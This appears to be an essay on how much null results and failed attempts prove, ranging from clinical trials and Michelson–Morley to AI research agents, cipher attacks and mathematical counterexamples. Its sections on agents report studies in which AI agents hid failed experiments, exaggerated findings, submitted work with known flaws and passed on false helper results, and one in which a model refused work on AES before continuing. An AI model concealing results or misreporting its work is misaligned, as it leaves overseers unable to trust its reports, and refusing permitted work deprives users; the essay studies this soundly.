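A health service choosing between two blood-pressure drugs should probably use the equivalence test, because it needs to know whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The Bayes factor is better suited to testing a theory that predicts the size of an effect.

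### The Michelson–Morley experiment

In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested the theory, held by most physicists, that light was a wave in a medium called the aether and that the Earth moved through it at about 30 kilometres a second as it orbited the Sun. If so, light should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of the Earth's motion than across it.

Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombined them, which produced a pattern of bright and dark fringes. They then turned the apparatus so that the arms exchanged places, which should have shifted the fringes.

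The theory predicted by how much. If each arm has length L, the light travelling along the motion falls behind by a distance of about L × v²/c², where v is the Earth's speed and c the speed of light. A quarter turn reverses the delay, so the total change is twice this. The Earth's speed is one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which makes v²/c² one in 100 million. Mirrors reflected the light back and forth until each path was about 11 metres long, or roughly 20 million wavelengths. The expected shift was therefore

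2 × 20,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.4 fringes

The theory that Michelson and Morley tested predicted a shift of 0.4 fringes. They reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of that, and probably less than a fortieth, so their instrument could have detected a shift of about 0.02 fringes. Few clinical trials have anything close to this margin between the expected effect and the smallest detectable one.

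Michelson had tried the experiment alone in 1881 with a much shorter light path. He found no effect then either, but the expected shift was only about 0.04 fringes, barely larger than the measurement errors. He and Morley later admitted that people could reasonably doubt the result. They made the path about ten times longer, which increased the predicted shift by the same factor.

Even the 1887 result had a limited scope. Because the shift depends on the square of the speed, limiting the shift to one-fortieth of its expected size still allowed about a sixth of the expected speed. The prediction also assumed that the apparatus kept its shape. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz defended the aether by suggesting that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to cancel the shift. The experiment had convincingly ruled out the predicted shift, but physicists gave up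 the aether only after Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary.

### Null results that nobody publishes

Readers can weigh null results only if they can find them. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which 96% of standard psychology articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive, so researchers almost certainly left null results unpublished, or changed their hypotheses or analyses until they had something significant to report. AI agents that run experiments can also hide their failures.

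Missing studies distort the published evidence. If journals had published only the five significant trials of clot-dissolving drugs, pooling them would probably have exaggerated the benefit. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, a 2023 analysis of psychiatric trials, found that underpowered trials reported larger effects than adequately powered ones, as would be expected if small trials with null results often go unpublished.

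*The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses a model to suggest that journals may be filtering out the more reliable results. If 10% of tested effects are real and studies have 35% power, null results are correct 93% of the time and significant results only 44%. Null results still seem less informative than significant ones, although the paper calls them "more informative" because they are correct more often. The probability of no effect was already 90% before the study, and a null result raises it by only three points. A significant result raises the probability of a real effect from 10% to 44%.

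*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that hidden null results bias a conclusion only if they are evidence of absence and relevant to the theory. In its example, researchers test whether jelly beans cause acne, one colour at a time. Green gives a significant result and the 19 other colours do not. If those 19 tests were too weak to count as evidence of absence, then by the paper's argument, omitting them would not bias the conclusion. But readers still need to know that there were 20 tests, because if jelly beans have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

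*Registered reports* remove much of the incentive to hide null results. Researchers submit their plan to a journal, which decides before the outcome is known whether to publish the study. In the comparison that Patra and Jha cite, 44% of registered reports had a positive result for the first hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard articles. Some of this gap may arise because researchers prefer the format for effects they already doubt. But the gap is so large that selection for positive results in standard articles is probably a major cause.

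The format has not changed the literature as a whole. Patra and Jha also cite a 2026 analysis of biomedical papers that report p-values, in which the share with at least one significant p-value stayed between 94% and 98% from 1998 to 2025. This measure is cruder, because a paper with a null main result can still contain a significant p-value.

A registered report can also be too small to show anything, and publication does not strengthen its null result. But reviewers see the plan early enough to ask for more participants or a better margin, before they know which conclusion the change will favour.

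## When does a failed attempt show that a method cannot work?

In a drug trial, every treated patient takes the same drug, so a null result is evidence about that drug. To test an idea for a better algorithm, however, someone first has to write a program that implements it. If the program does badly, the fault may lie in the idea or only in the program.

People use failures like this to support three different claims:

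- This program failed.
- The idea fails in ordinary hands, meaning that most competent people or AI agents who tried it with a normal amount of effort would get no benefit.
- No version of the idea can work.

A single failed run shows only that one implementation of a method failed. To find out whether the method usually fails when typical researchers try it, a researcher can have several people or agents implement it separately and compare their results. But even many failed implementations cannot confirm that every version would fail. That usually requires a proof, such as an impossibility theorem.

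### How a good idea can give a bad result

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 100 research tasks based on published science. Several of the failures it describes were caused by how the systems carried out an idea, not by the idea itself.

An agent with too little computing power tried to reproduce a method that lets a robot pick objects out of a bin. The method had succeeded 82% to 91% of the time in the original work, but the agent's version never succeeded in 50 test bins. The agent declared the hypothesis about the method "falsified in its strong form", even though it reported that it had used images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of 4056 × 3040 and had trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139.

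A bug probably caused another agent's failure. The agent rebuilt a method that estimates the time of day from gene activity, but its program output about 11.5 hours for every sample. This was within two hours of the correct time for 16.7% of samples, exactly the rate expected from random guessing. A program that gives the same output for every input is usually broken, but the agent presented the result as a discovery about which patterns in biological data the method relies on.

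The fault can also lie outside the program. One agent found that an image-restoration model took 73 seconds to process an image and then hung. It decided that such models were too slow for its graphics processor and switched to weaker ones. The likely cause was leftover jobs that the agent had killed without cleaning up, as it noted elsewhere in its log.

Poor tuning is harder to notice, because the program runs normally. Most learning programs have settings that someone must choose, and a method may do well with some and badly with others. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe several programs that AI agents wrote for the same type of classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. On a task about hand gestures, two of the programs were right 55.9% of the time and another only 17.1%. The poor one stopped after 300 steps, before it had settled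 on an answer. It also differed in other settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap the early stop caused. All three scored below the baseline, a standard method without the new idea, which was right 68.4% of the time, but someone who saw only the worst program would have thought the classifier hopeless.

A comparison can also go wrong because of the baseline. In an energy-forecasting task that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent compared a simple model with a baseline neural network. The simple model's error was 6% and the network's was 49%, so the agent concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. However, it had given only the simple model recent values of the quantity being forecast, and its own analysis then found that the value one hour earlier was the best predictor. Because the network lacked the most useful information, its failure is weak evidence about neural networks in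 general. The baseline can also have the advantage, as when a new idea loses to one that has had years of tuning.

### How much do programs of the same idea differ?

Ning and colleagues measured how much an idea's result depends on the program written for it. They described each idea on a card that stated what every program had to do and what its author could choose. AI agents in separate sessions then wrote programs for each card, which stayed the same throughout. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 small tasks, in which a program had to sort the rows of a table into categories.

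One card proposed multiplying pairs of columns and adding the products as new columns. On a task with 231 test cases, the baseline got 216 right. Three programs that followed the card got 221 (2.16 percentage points better), 217 (0.43 points better) and 212 (1.73 points worse). Under the card's rule, any program that followed it and scored below the baseline would contradict the idea, so the third program refuted it even though the other two supported it.

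In the study's last and largest round, which covered 18 tasks, the scores of programs written for the same card had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. It was 1.17 (95% interval 0.46 to 1.70) for agents that could make only a few calls to the AI model and 0.98 (0.58 to 1.40) for agents that worked more freely, and both intervals were wide.

Small test sets explain part of this spread, because a few lucky answers can change a score. Such luck accounts for about a fifth of the variance for the restricted agents and a third for the others, by the study's estimate. The rest seems to reflect real differences between programs, because programs that did better than others for the same card on one part of the data also tended to do better on another part.

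A spread of one point matters more when the idea is expected to help only a little. Suppose the scores of programs that implement an idea are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows how often a good idea would then appear to fail.

| Programs averaged | Average below baseline if the idea really adds 0.5 points | Average below baseline if it really adds 2 points |
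|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 12 | 4% | under 0.001% |

One failed program can be good evidence that an idea has no large benefit, but it is poor evidence against a small one. If the idea adds nothing, the program would fall below the baseline half the time. That is only 1.6 times as often as if the idea added half a point, but 22 times as often as if it added two points.

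Rerunning a program is no substitute for writing new ones. In the last round, 78% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three random seeds, so most reruns added no information about the idea.

The study's own four primary tests were all null, with a smallest p-value of 0.56 after correction for multiple tests. For each of the two kinds of agent, one test was of whether someone choosing among four ideas would choose better with five programs per idea than with one. The other was of whether it mattered if they chose by the best or the average of three scores.

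This does not show that one program per idea is enough. For the restricted agents, the estimated benefit of five programs over one was 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.34. The average loss from choosing the wrong idea was only about 0.49 points, so the interval includes both considerable benefit and considerable harm. The two ways of choosing did equally well on 8 to 11 of the 18 tasks, depending on the test, which left few tasks that could show which was better. The ideas also differed from each other much more than programs of the same idea did, and when one idea is far ahead, a single program for each will usually identify it.

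A single success can mislead as well. When Ning and colleagues kept the highest-scoring program for the chosen idea, it beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points with restricted agents and 0.80 with freer ones. New programs for the same ideas beat the baseline by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this gap, and on the typical task it was close to zero.

All these numbers come from one kind of small task. The ideas in the later rounds belonged to four families, and a single AI model wrote all the programs in those rounds and judged whether they followed the cards. The spread could be much larger in work such as training a language model, where one bad setting can ruin the run.

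### What AI agents do with failed experiments

A careful agent would treat a failed experiment as a reason to check the program before giving up the idea. To test how agents behave over several days, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days and $3,000 for use of the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if for a major conference, and rejected both.

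One agent had to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. It tried six approaches that used signals from inside the model and dropped all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking for other approaches and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

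Before the agent finished, an AI reviewer it consulted made the same criticism, writing that failure of "six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents usually responded to such reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same approach. When the researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also ran experiments too small to settle the question and reported a negative finding.

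The agents were at least open about their failures. The researchers read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. In five cases a helper agent reported false results, and the main agent caught each one. The evidence comes from only a few runs, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards grand negative claims.

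Fei and colleagues found much worse reporting by AI agents. Eight AI systems each attempted the same 100 tasks once, for a total of 800 runs. A separate AI judge read each run's code, logs, data and final report and checked for 45 kinds of failure. In 78.1% of the runs, it marked the agent as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs to check the judge. The judge's labels matched theirs on 92% of individual labels, and the experts had also marked about 85% of the failures it marked. These figures are averages over all 45 kinds of failure. Fei and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy on concealment, so the 78.1% has an unknown margin of error.

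The category also covers more than hidden failures. In Fei and colleagues' example, an agent compared two programs for finding objects in images. They scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a measure where a usable program scores well above 0.5. The agent headlined a 9.8-fold improvement, which is badly misleading, but it did state that both scores were low. Some of the 78.1% may therefore be cases where agents exaggerated but disclosed the bad result somewhere in the report.

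Fei and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, and this kind of failure was among the ten most common for every model, so the choice of AI model does not explain the difference between the two studies. Kirgis and colleagues used a narrower definition, and their agents had days to work, repeated reviews and instructions to double-check the helpers. Either the definition or the working conditions could explain much of the difference, but no study has varied them separately.

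Checking for flaws would not be enough if the agent ignored what it found. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but submitted the work without fixing the flaw.

An agent can also produce a null result because someone wants one. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show no correlation. Both had to use methods that a researcher could defend.

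The agent looking for a link found that 10 extra units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The agent looking for no link found a difference of +0.005 points (95% interval −0.050 to 0.060). Fa and Culjak describe these conclusions as conflicting, but the second interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the null result is compatible with the link. The second interval is also more than twice as wide, so the agent reached its null result partly through a less precise analysis. A reader who saw only "no evidence of an association" would not know either of these facts.

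### What makes a failure informative

A failed attempt is like an empty search, and its sensitivity is the chance that it would have succeeded if the idea were good. Researchers can raise this chance and give readers a way to judge it.

The first check is a positive control, a case that the program should be able to handle. One agent in the study by Fei and colleagues tested whether models could detect slips in simulated data, found that none was right more than 85% of the time, and declared its hypothesis refuted. In an earlier version with larger slips, accuracy had reached 100%, which suggested that the models could detect slips but that those in the later test were too faint. The agent could have reported how small a slip the models could detect.

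A control that the researcher invents may be too easy, so it also helps to reproduce a published success with the same pipeline. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 461 experiments from 51 published papers, giving them the question, an outline of the method and some of the code. The best agent produced a complete, correct and working experiment only 0.5% of the time, and agents often left out essential parts of the code. These experiments had already worked for the original researchers, so if such an agent had tried a new idea and failed, the failure would have been almost no evidence against the idea. Today's agents are far better at writing code, but this check is still worth making for each new agent and type of task.

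Testing an idea with several independent programs shows whether the failure depends on one programmer's choices. As with repeated searches, the programs are more useful if different people or AI models write them. The description of the idea should also stay fixed, as it did on the cards that Ning and colleagues used, so that nobody can rescue the idea by changing its description.

Researchers should also state how much tuning they did, because "we tuned the settings" could mean three tries or three thousand. If someone tries 60 random settings from a stated range and none works, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share of that range that works. This limit does not apply to settings outside the range, and the search can miss a method that works only in a very small part of the range. Any baseline used for comparison should get the same amount of tuning.

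A failure is most informative when it comes with a diagnosis that leads to a new prediction. Suppose multiplying pairs of columns fails on a task, and the researcher suspects that the categories don't depend on combinations of columns. The same program should then succeed on artificial data whose categories do depend on combinations, and the benefit should shrink as the researcher weakens that dependence. If both predictions hold, other people can work out where the idea is worth trying. If the program fails even on the artificial data, the diagnosis is wrong or there is a bug. The robot agent could have tested its own explanation similarly by raising the image resolution and seeing whether the robot began to pick up objects.

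Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with a serious attempt to disprove it. If the claim is that a method fails, this means trying hard to make the method work. They point out that such attempts take little effort with agents, which removes the usual reason for skipping them. For example, a researcher could give a second agent the same budget and tell it to find a version that works.

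Other people can judge whether a failed attempt counts against a method only if they can see what happened. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Without logs, an outsider may be unable to tell a failed idea from a program that ran out of time. On one task in *The Implementation Lottery*, 55 programs timed out, and 29 of them finished when the researchers ran fewer programs at once.

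### When is it reasonable to stop?

A defender of a failed idea can always reply that it would have worked with a better programmer, more tuning or a larger computer. If researchers must rule out all of these before a failure counts against an idea, they may never abandon bad ideas.

The objection is correct that a failed attempt does not show that every version of a method would fail. But a team can still drop the method if it judges that another attempt is unlikely to be worth the resources it would need.

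Suppose a team thinks a method has a 30% chance of being good. A serious attempt takes one month and succeeds half the time if the method is good. Success would save ten months of work. The first attempt has a 15% chance of succeeding, so on average it saves 1.5 months for a cost of one. If it fails, the probability that the method is good falls to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

A second attempt would have only a 9% chance of succeeding and would save about 0.9 months on average, which is less time than the attempt would take. The team should stop, even though there is still almost a one in five chance that the method is good.

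If an AI agent could make the same attempt at a tenth of the cost, the team should continue until five attempts have failed. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the method is good would then be about 1.3%.

Ning and colleagues tested a cautious rule of this kind on 18 tasks. The rule accepted an idea only if the average score of its five programs beat the baseline in preliminary tests. They then checked each idea with twelve new programs. With restricted agents, the rule reduced the number of tasks with a harmful adoption from six to three, but on five tasks (27.8%) it rejected an idea that was better than the baseline. With freer agents, the number of tasks with a harmful adoption fell from four to two, and the rule rejected a better idea on three tasks (16.7%).

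The rule may still have been sensible. The ideas that people would have chosen without it improved accuracy by only a fraction of a point on average, so missing one may have made little difference, and a harmful idea can lower accuracy by more than a good one raises it. But a reader who took each rejection as proof that the idea was bad would often have been wrong.

A team can therefore record that it stopped, what it tried and what would make it try again, without claiming that the method cannot work. The agent looking for a detector could have reported that six approaches had failed in small tests. But it had more than 100 hours and over half of its budget left, so even stopping was probably premature.

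## What is a long record of failed attempts worth?

Cryptographers rely on much longer records of failure than the six failed attempts that convinced an AI agent its detector could not exist. They trust a cipher, a method of scrambling data, largely because many people have tried to break it and nobody has succeeded. A proof of security would be better, but it would be very hard to get. If P equalled NP, an attacker could in principle break every kind of encryption in common use on the internet, so proving that one of them resists all fast attacks would prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has managed. Mathematicians likewise believe some conjectures partly because nobody has found a counterexample.

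### Counting attempts instead of years

The more likely an attempt to break a cipher was to find a flaw if one existed, the more its failure lowers the odds that there is one. A year in which nobody tries doesn't change those odds.

People often cite how many years a scheme has gone unbroken because years are easy to count. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has been a US standard since 2001 and has gone 25 years without a practical break. If that were all we knew, and each year were an independent trial with the same risk, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk at about 3/25, or 12%. For a scheme that has survived two years, the exact equation gives 78%. No bank would accept either figure, so if confidence in AES is justified, it must rest on how hard people have tried to break it.

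The attempts also have to differ from each other. Suppose a new cipher has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and 20 teams attack it, each with an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If all of them fail, the probability of a flaw drops to about 1%. Now suppose half of the possible flaws can be found only with a technique that none of the teams knows. After the same 20 failures, the probability is still 34%, and a thousand more teams of the same kind could not bring it below 33%. One failed attempt with the missing technique would lower it to about 20%, even if that attempt had only a 50% chance of finding such a flaw.

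### HAWK and SIKE

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the search.

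HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker sees a disguised description of the grid and has to work out how it relates to the original. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain extra symmetry, a way of moving the grid onto itself, would lead to an attack. They had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found in HAWK's grid, and Mythos found one.

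The attack Anthropic published reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published.

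The attack was easy to check because it is code that can be run. Anyone can try it on a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had released as a challenge, and see within hours whether it recovers the secret key.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, someone had simply done "a much more thorough job applying all of our known tools". Experts had those two years to follow up the open question about symmetry, and apparently none followed it far enough.

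Several copies of Mythos worked in parallel, and the first to consider the symmetry rejected it as infeasible. A second copy found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. If only the first copy had looked, Mythos might have missed it too, and HAWK's record would have seemed a little stronger.

SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, had a different weakness in its record. Its central idea dated from 2011, and it had been in the competition since 2017. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely with an attack that, Anthropic notes, took an hour on a laptop. SIKE's messages included extra information that seemed harmless. Castryck and Decru recovered the secret from that information using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew. Larger keys could not fix the flaw. More hours with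 the usual methods might not have exposed it either, because the reviewers needed a different kind of mathematics.

### The same searcher on several ciphers

Anthropic also used Mythos to attack established ciphers. These scramble data by repeating the same operation over many rounds, and cryptographers test weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how close the best attacks come to breaking the full cipher. LEA is a cipher for small devices, and Serpent is an older general-purpose one.

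| Target | Best attack before | Attack by Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, full | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower than the new one | 2^89 steps |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 steps | under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 steps | practical to run |

None of the three cipher attacks threatens a full cipher. The one on AES would also require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Reporting that the best attack breaks 7 of 10 rounds, with an impossible amount of data, is far more informative than calling the cipher "unbroken", because it shows how much of the cipher attacks have reached.

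AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and Mythos made much less progress there than on LEA or Serpent. We would expect this if earlier researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. It could also mean that AES is a better design, and four targets are too few to tell which explanation is right. According to Green, ciphers like AES may hold up well in general because their designers deliberately make them messy, whereas schemes such as HAWK need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit.

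The AI model Mythos at first refused to work on AES, claiming that nobody could improve on the known attacks. When its early runs found nothing, it explained that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems too soon, it rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and it eventually found an improved attack. A strong record can therefore discourage further attempts, and without them the evidence for a cipher's security stops growing even as the cipher ages.

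### Two counterexamples in mathematics

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian of such a map is a formula for how much it stretches space near each point. If the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point, meaning that nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible everywhere.

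In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With u = 1 + xy, the map turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. For the second input, u is −1/2, the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give zero. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) provides a computer-checked verification dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

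Finding the map was much harder. For three formulas of this degree, the Jacobian can have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. Each formula has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. Trying just −1, 0 and 1 for all 360 coefficients would mean checking about 10^172 maps, and would still miss this one because some of its coefficients are larger.

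Mathematicians have since worked out why the map exists. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it back into a linear and a quadratic part, and three inputs give the same output. But the three ways are far enough apart that a small change cannot turn one into another, so the operation is still reversible near each input. The difficult part is reducing this to three ordinary variables, and Tao calls it a miracle that this works. Someone thinking about factoring cubics had a much better chance of finding the counterexample than someone trying random coefficients.

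The record behind the conjecture was also weaker than its 87 years suggest, because much of the effort went into proving it. By 2004, mathematicians had published at least five incorrect proofs. That year a respected expert vouched for a new proof of the two-dimensional case, but it was flawed too, as editors noted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*. Repeated failures to prove a statement don't support it the way failed searches for a counterexample would, and if anything they are slight evidence against it. Experts seem to have been appropriately cautious. A 2015 book quoted on Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* reports that the conjecture was widely believed to hold in two dimensions and suspected to fail in higher ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

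The unit distance conjecture required a different kind of counterexample. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four others at that distance, which makes nearly 2n pairs. With a spacing of one-fifth, most points have 12, because moving three squares across and four up also covers a distance of 1. A large grid with this spacing has nearly 6n pairs. Finer grids give even more pairs, but the number grows only slightly faster than n. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better.

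An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture is about how the number of pairs grows as n becomes very large, so no single drawing could have disproved it. A disproof needs a construction that works for larger and larger sets, and a proof that the number of pairs outgrows Erdős's limit. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Checking it took more work than putting two points into a formula, but the reviewers only had to follow one argument, while anyone searching for a disproof had to choose among endless possible constructions. Small examples offer little guidance about very large sets, and people who expected grids to be nearly the best had little reason to look for anything else.

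### What a proof adds

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log n steps for n samples. Over the next 60 years, researchers reduced the constant factor but not the rate of growth, and many came to think of n log n as the limit. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, more cautiously describes the need for the logarithm as a long-open question.

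Experts were more confident about the related problem of multiplying two n-digit numbers. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that people widely believed n log n time was optimal. Harvey had helped find the first algorithm that fast.

In October 2026, OpenAI published slightly faster algorithms for both problems. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the first of these an improvement in a "VERY theoretical sense". On November 24, OpenAI went much further on the Fourier transform, publishing a faster method and a proof that no linear circuit can do much better. Each step in a linear circuit forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. Every such circuit for the Fourier transform of n numbers needs at least a constant times n√(log n) steps. For any ε above zero, some circuit needs only about n(log n)^(1/2 +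 ε), which is almost the same. The practical gain is small. For a signal of a million samples, Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four or five, and the unknown constants could cancel it.

The new lower bound applies to every linear circuit, including any that a future AI system might design, while the 60-year record covered only the circuits people had thought of. However, the proof doesn't cover algorithms that do something other than form weighted sums, and it doesn't count the work of moving data. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved a narrower result, that a circuit needs about n log n steps if none of its weights is larger than 1. That theorem is still true, so the faster circuits must use larger weights. They disproved only the belief that the limit held for all weights.

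OpenAI supplied the proof in a form that Lean can check. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it and gave the checker an altered statement with the exponent 1/3, which it correctly rejected.

A long record of failure can also correctly suggest that something is impossible, even when experts discount it. Since the late 1960s, researchers had looked without success for a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in close to n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that such a method existed. OpenAI proved in November that the best possible exponent is 9/4, so the method those colleagues expected does not exist.

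### Records that have held

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they write that the weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed". Every earlier attempt to break the affected algorithms therefore either missed them or remained secret. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. Neither the NCSC nor the companies saw an immediate threat.

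RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance, seems to be unbroken. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that, two days before the joint statement, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who said the findings did not break it. RSA-2048 depends on the difficulty of factoring a number of about 617 digits into its two primes. Anyone who found the primes could prove it by multiplying them together.

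How much this adds to RSA's record depends on how hard the companies' models tried to break it, which the companies have not disclosed. The models' failure is valuable new evidence if they made a serious attempt with methods that had just succeeded elsewhere, but it adds nothing if they barely tried. Green thinks too few people have studied even RSA for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

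Secrecy weakens every record of this kind. A mathematician who finds a counterexample usually wants to publish it, but a spy agency or criminal who breaks a cipher has good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a published attack is therefore weaker evidence that a cipher is secure than knowing that nobody had found one would be. Clinical trials have the reverse problem, since their failures tend to go unpublished.

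In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes AI attacks as a way to strengthen cryptography, which seems right provided that people know what the AI can find. A record of failures is evidence about the people and tools that failed, and a new kind of searcher can succeed where they all shared a blind spot. The new searcher's failures need the same examination. Mythos found the weakness in HAWK but missed dozens of flaws in curl, so its failure to break a cipher would mean more if it had first rediscovered known breaks in similar ciphers.

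People who run computer systems have to choose an algorithm before anyone has done all of this. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics from the weakened algorithms, and both companies plan to finish moving to them in the first half of 2027. But the new standards have shorter records of failed attacks than RSA. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that their plans need to keep pace. One precaution is to combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

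## How can anyone establish that nobody has done something before?

A researcher who writes "we are the first to prove this" is also relying on a search that found no earlier proof. This is a claim of absence about everything anyone has written on the subject. Nobody can read all of that, and search engines mostly find texts that share the searcher's words. A single earlier paper refutes the claim, even if it appeared in an obscure journal or made the point in passing.

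Some versions of this claim are stronger than others. "Nobody has done this" covers unpublished work too, including private notebooks, company files and results that people thought too minor to publish. "Nobody has published this" covers only the literature. "We searched these databases and did not find it" describes only the result of a search. A good search can be strong evidence that nobody has published something, but it reveals little about unpublished work.

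### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed his unsolved problems in hundreds of papers and letters. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

On the website's page for each open problem, Bloom warns that the status is only his current belief and that he may not know of papers that solve it. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that in practice "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

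In October 2025, Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a solution. He and Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten.

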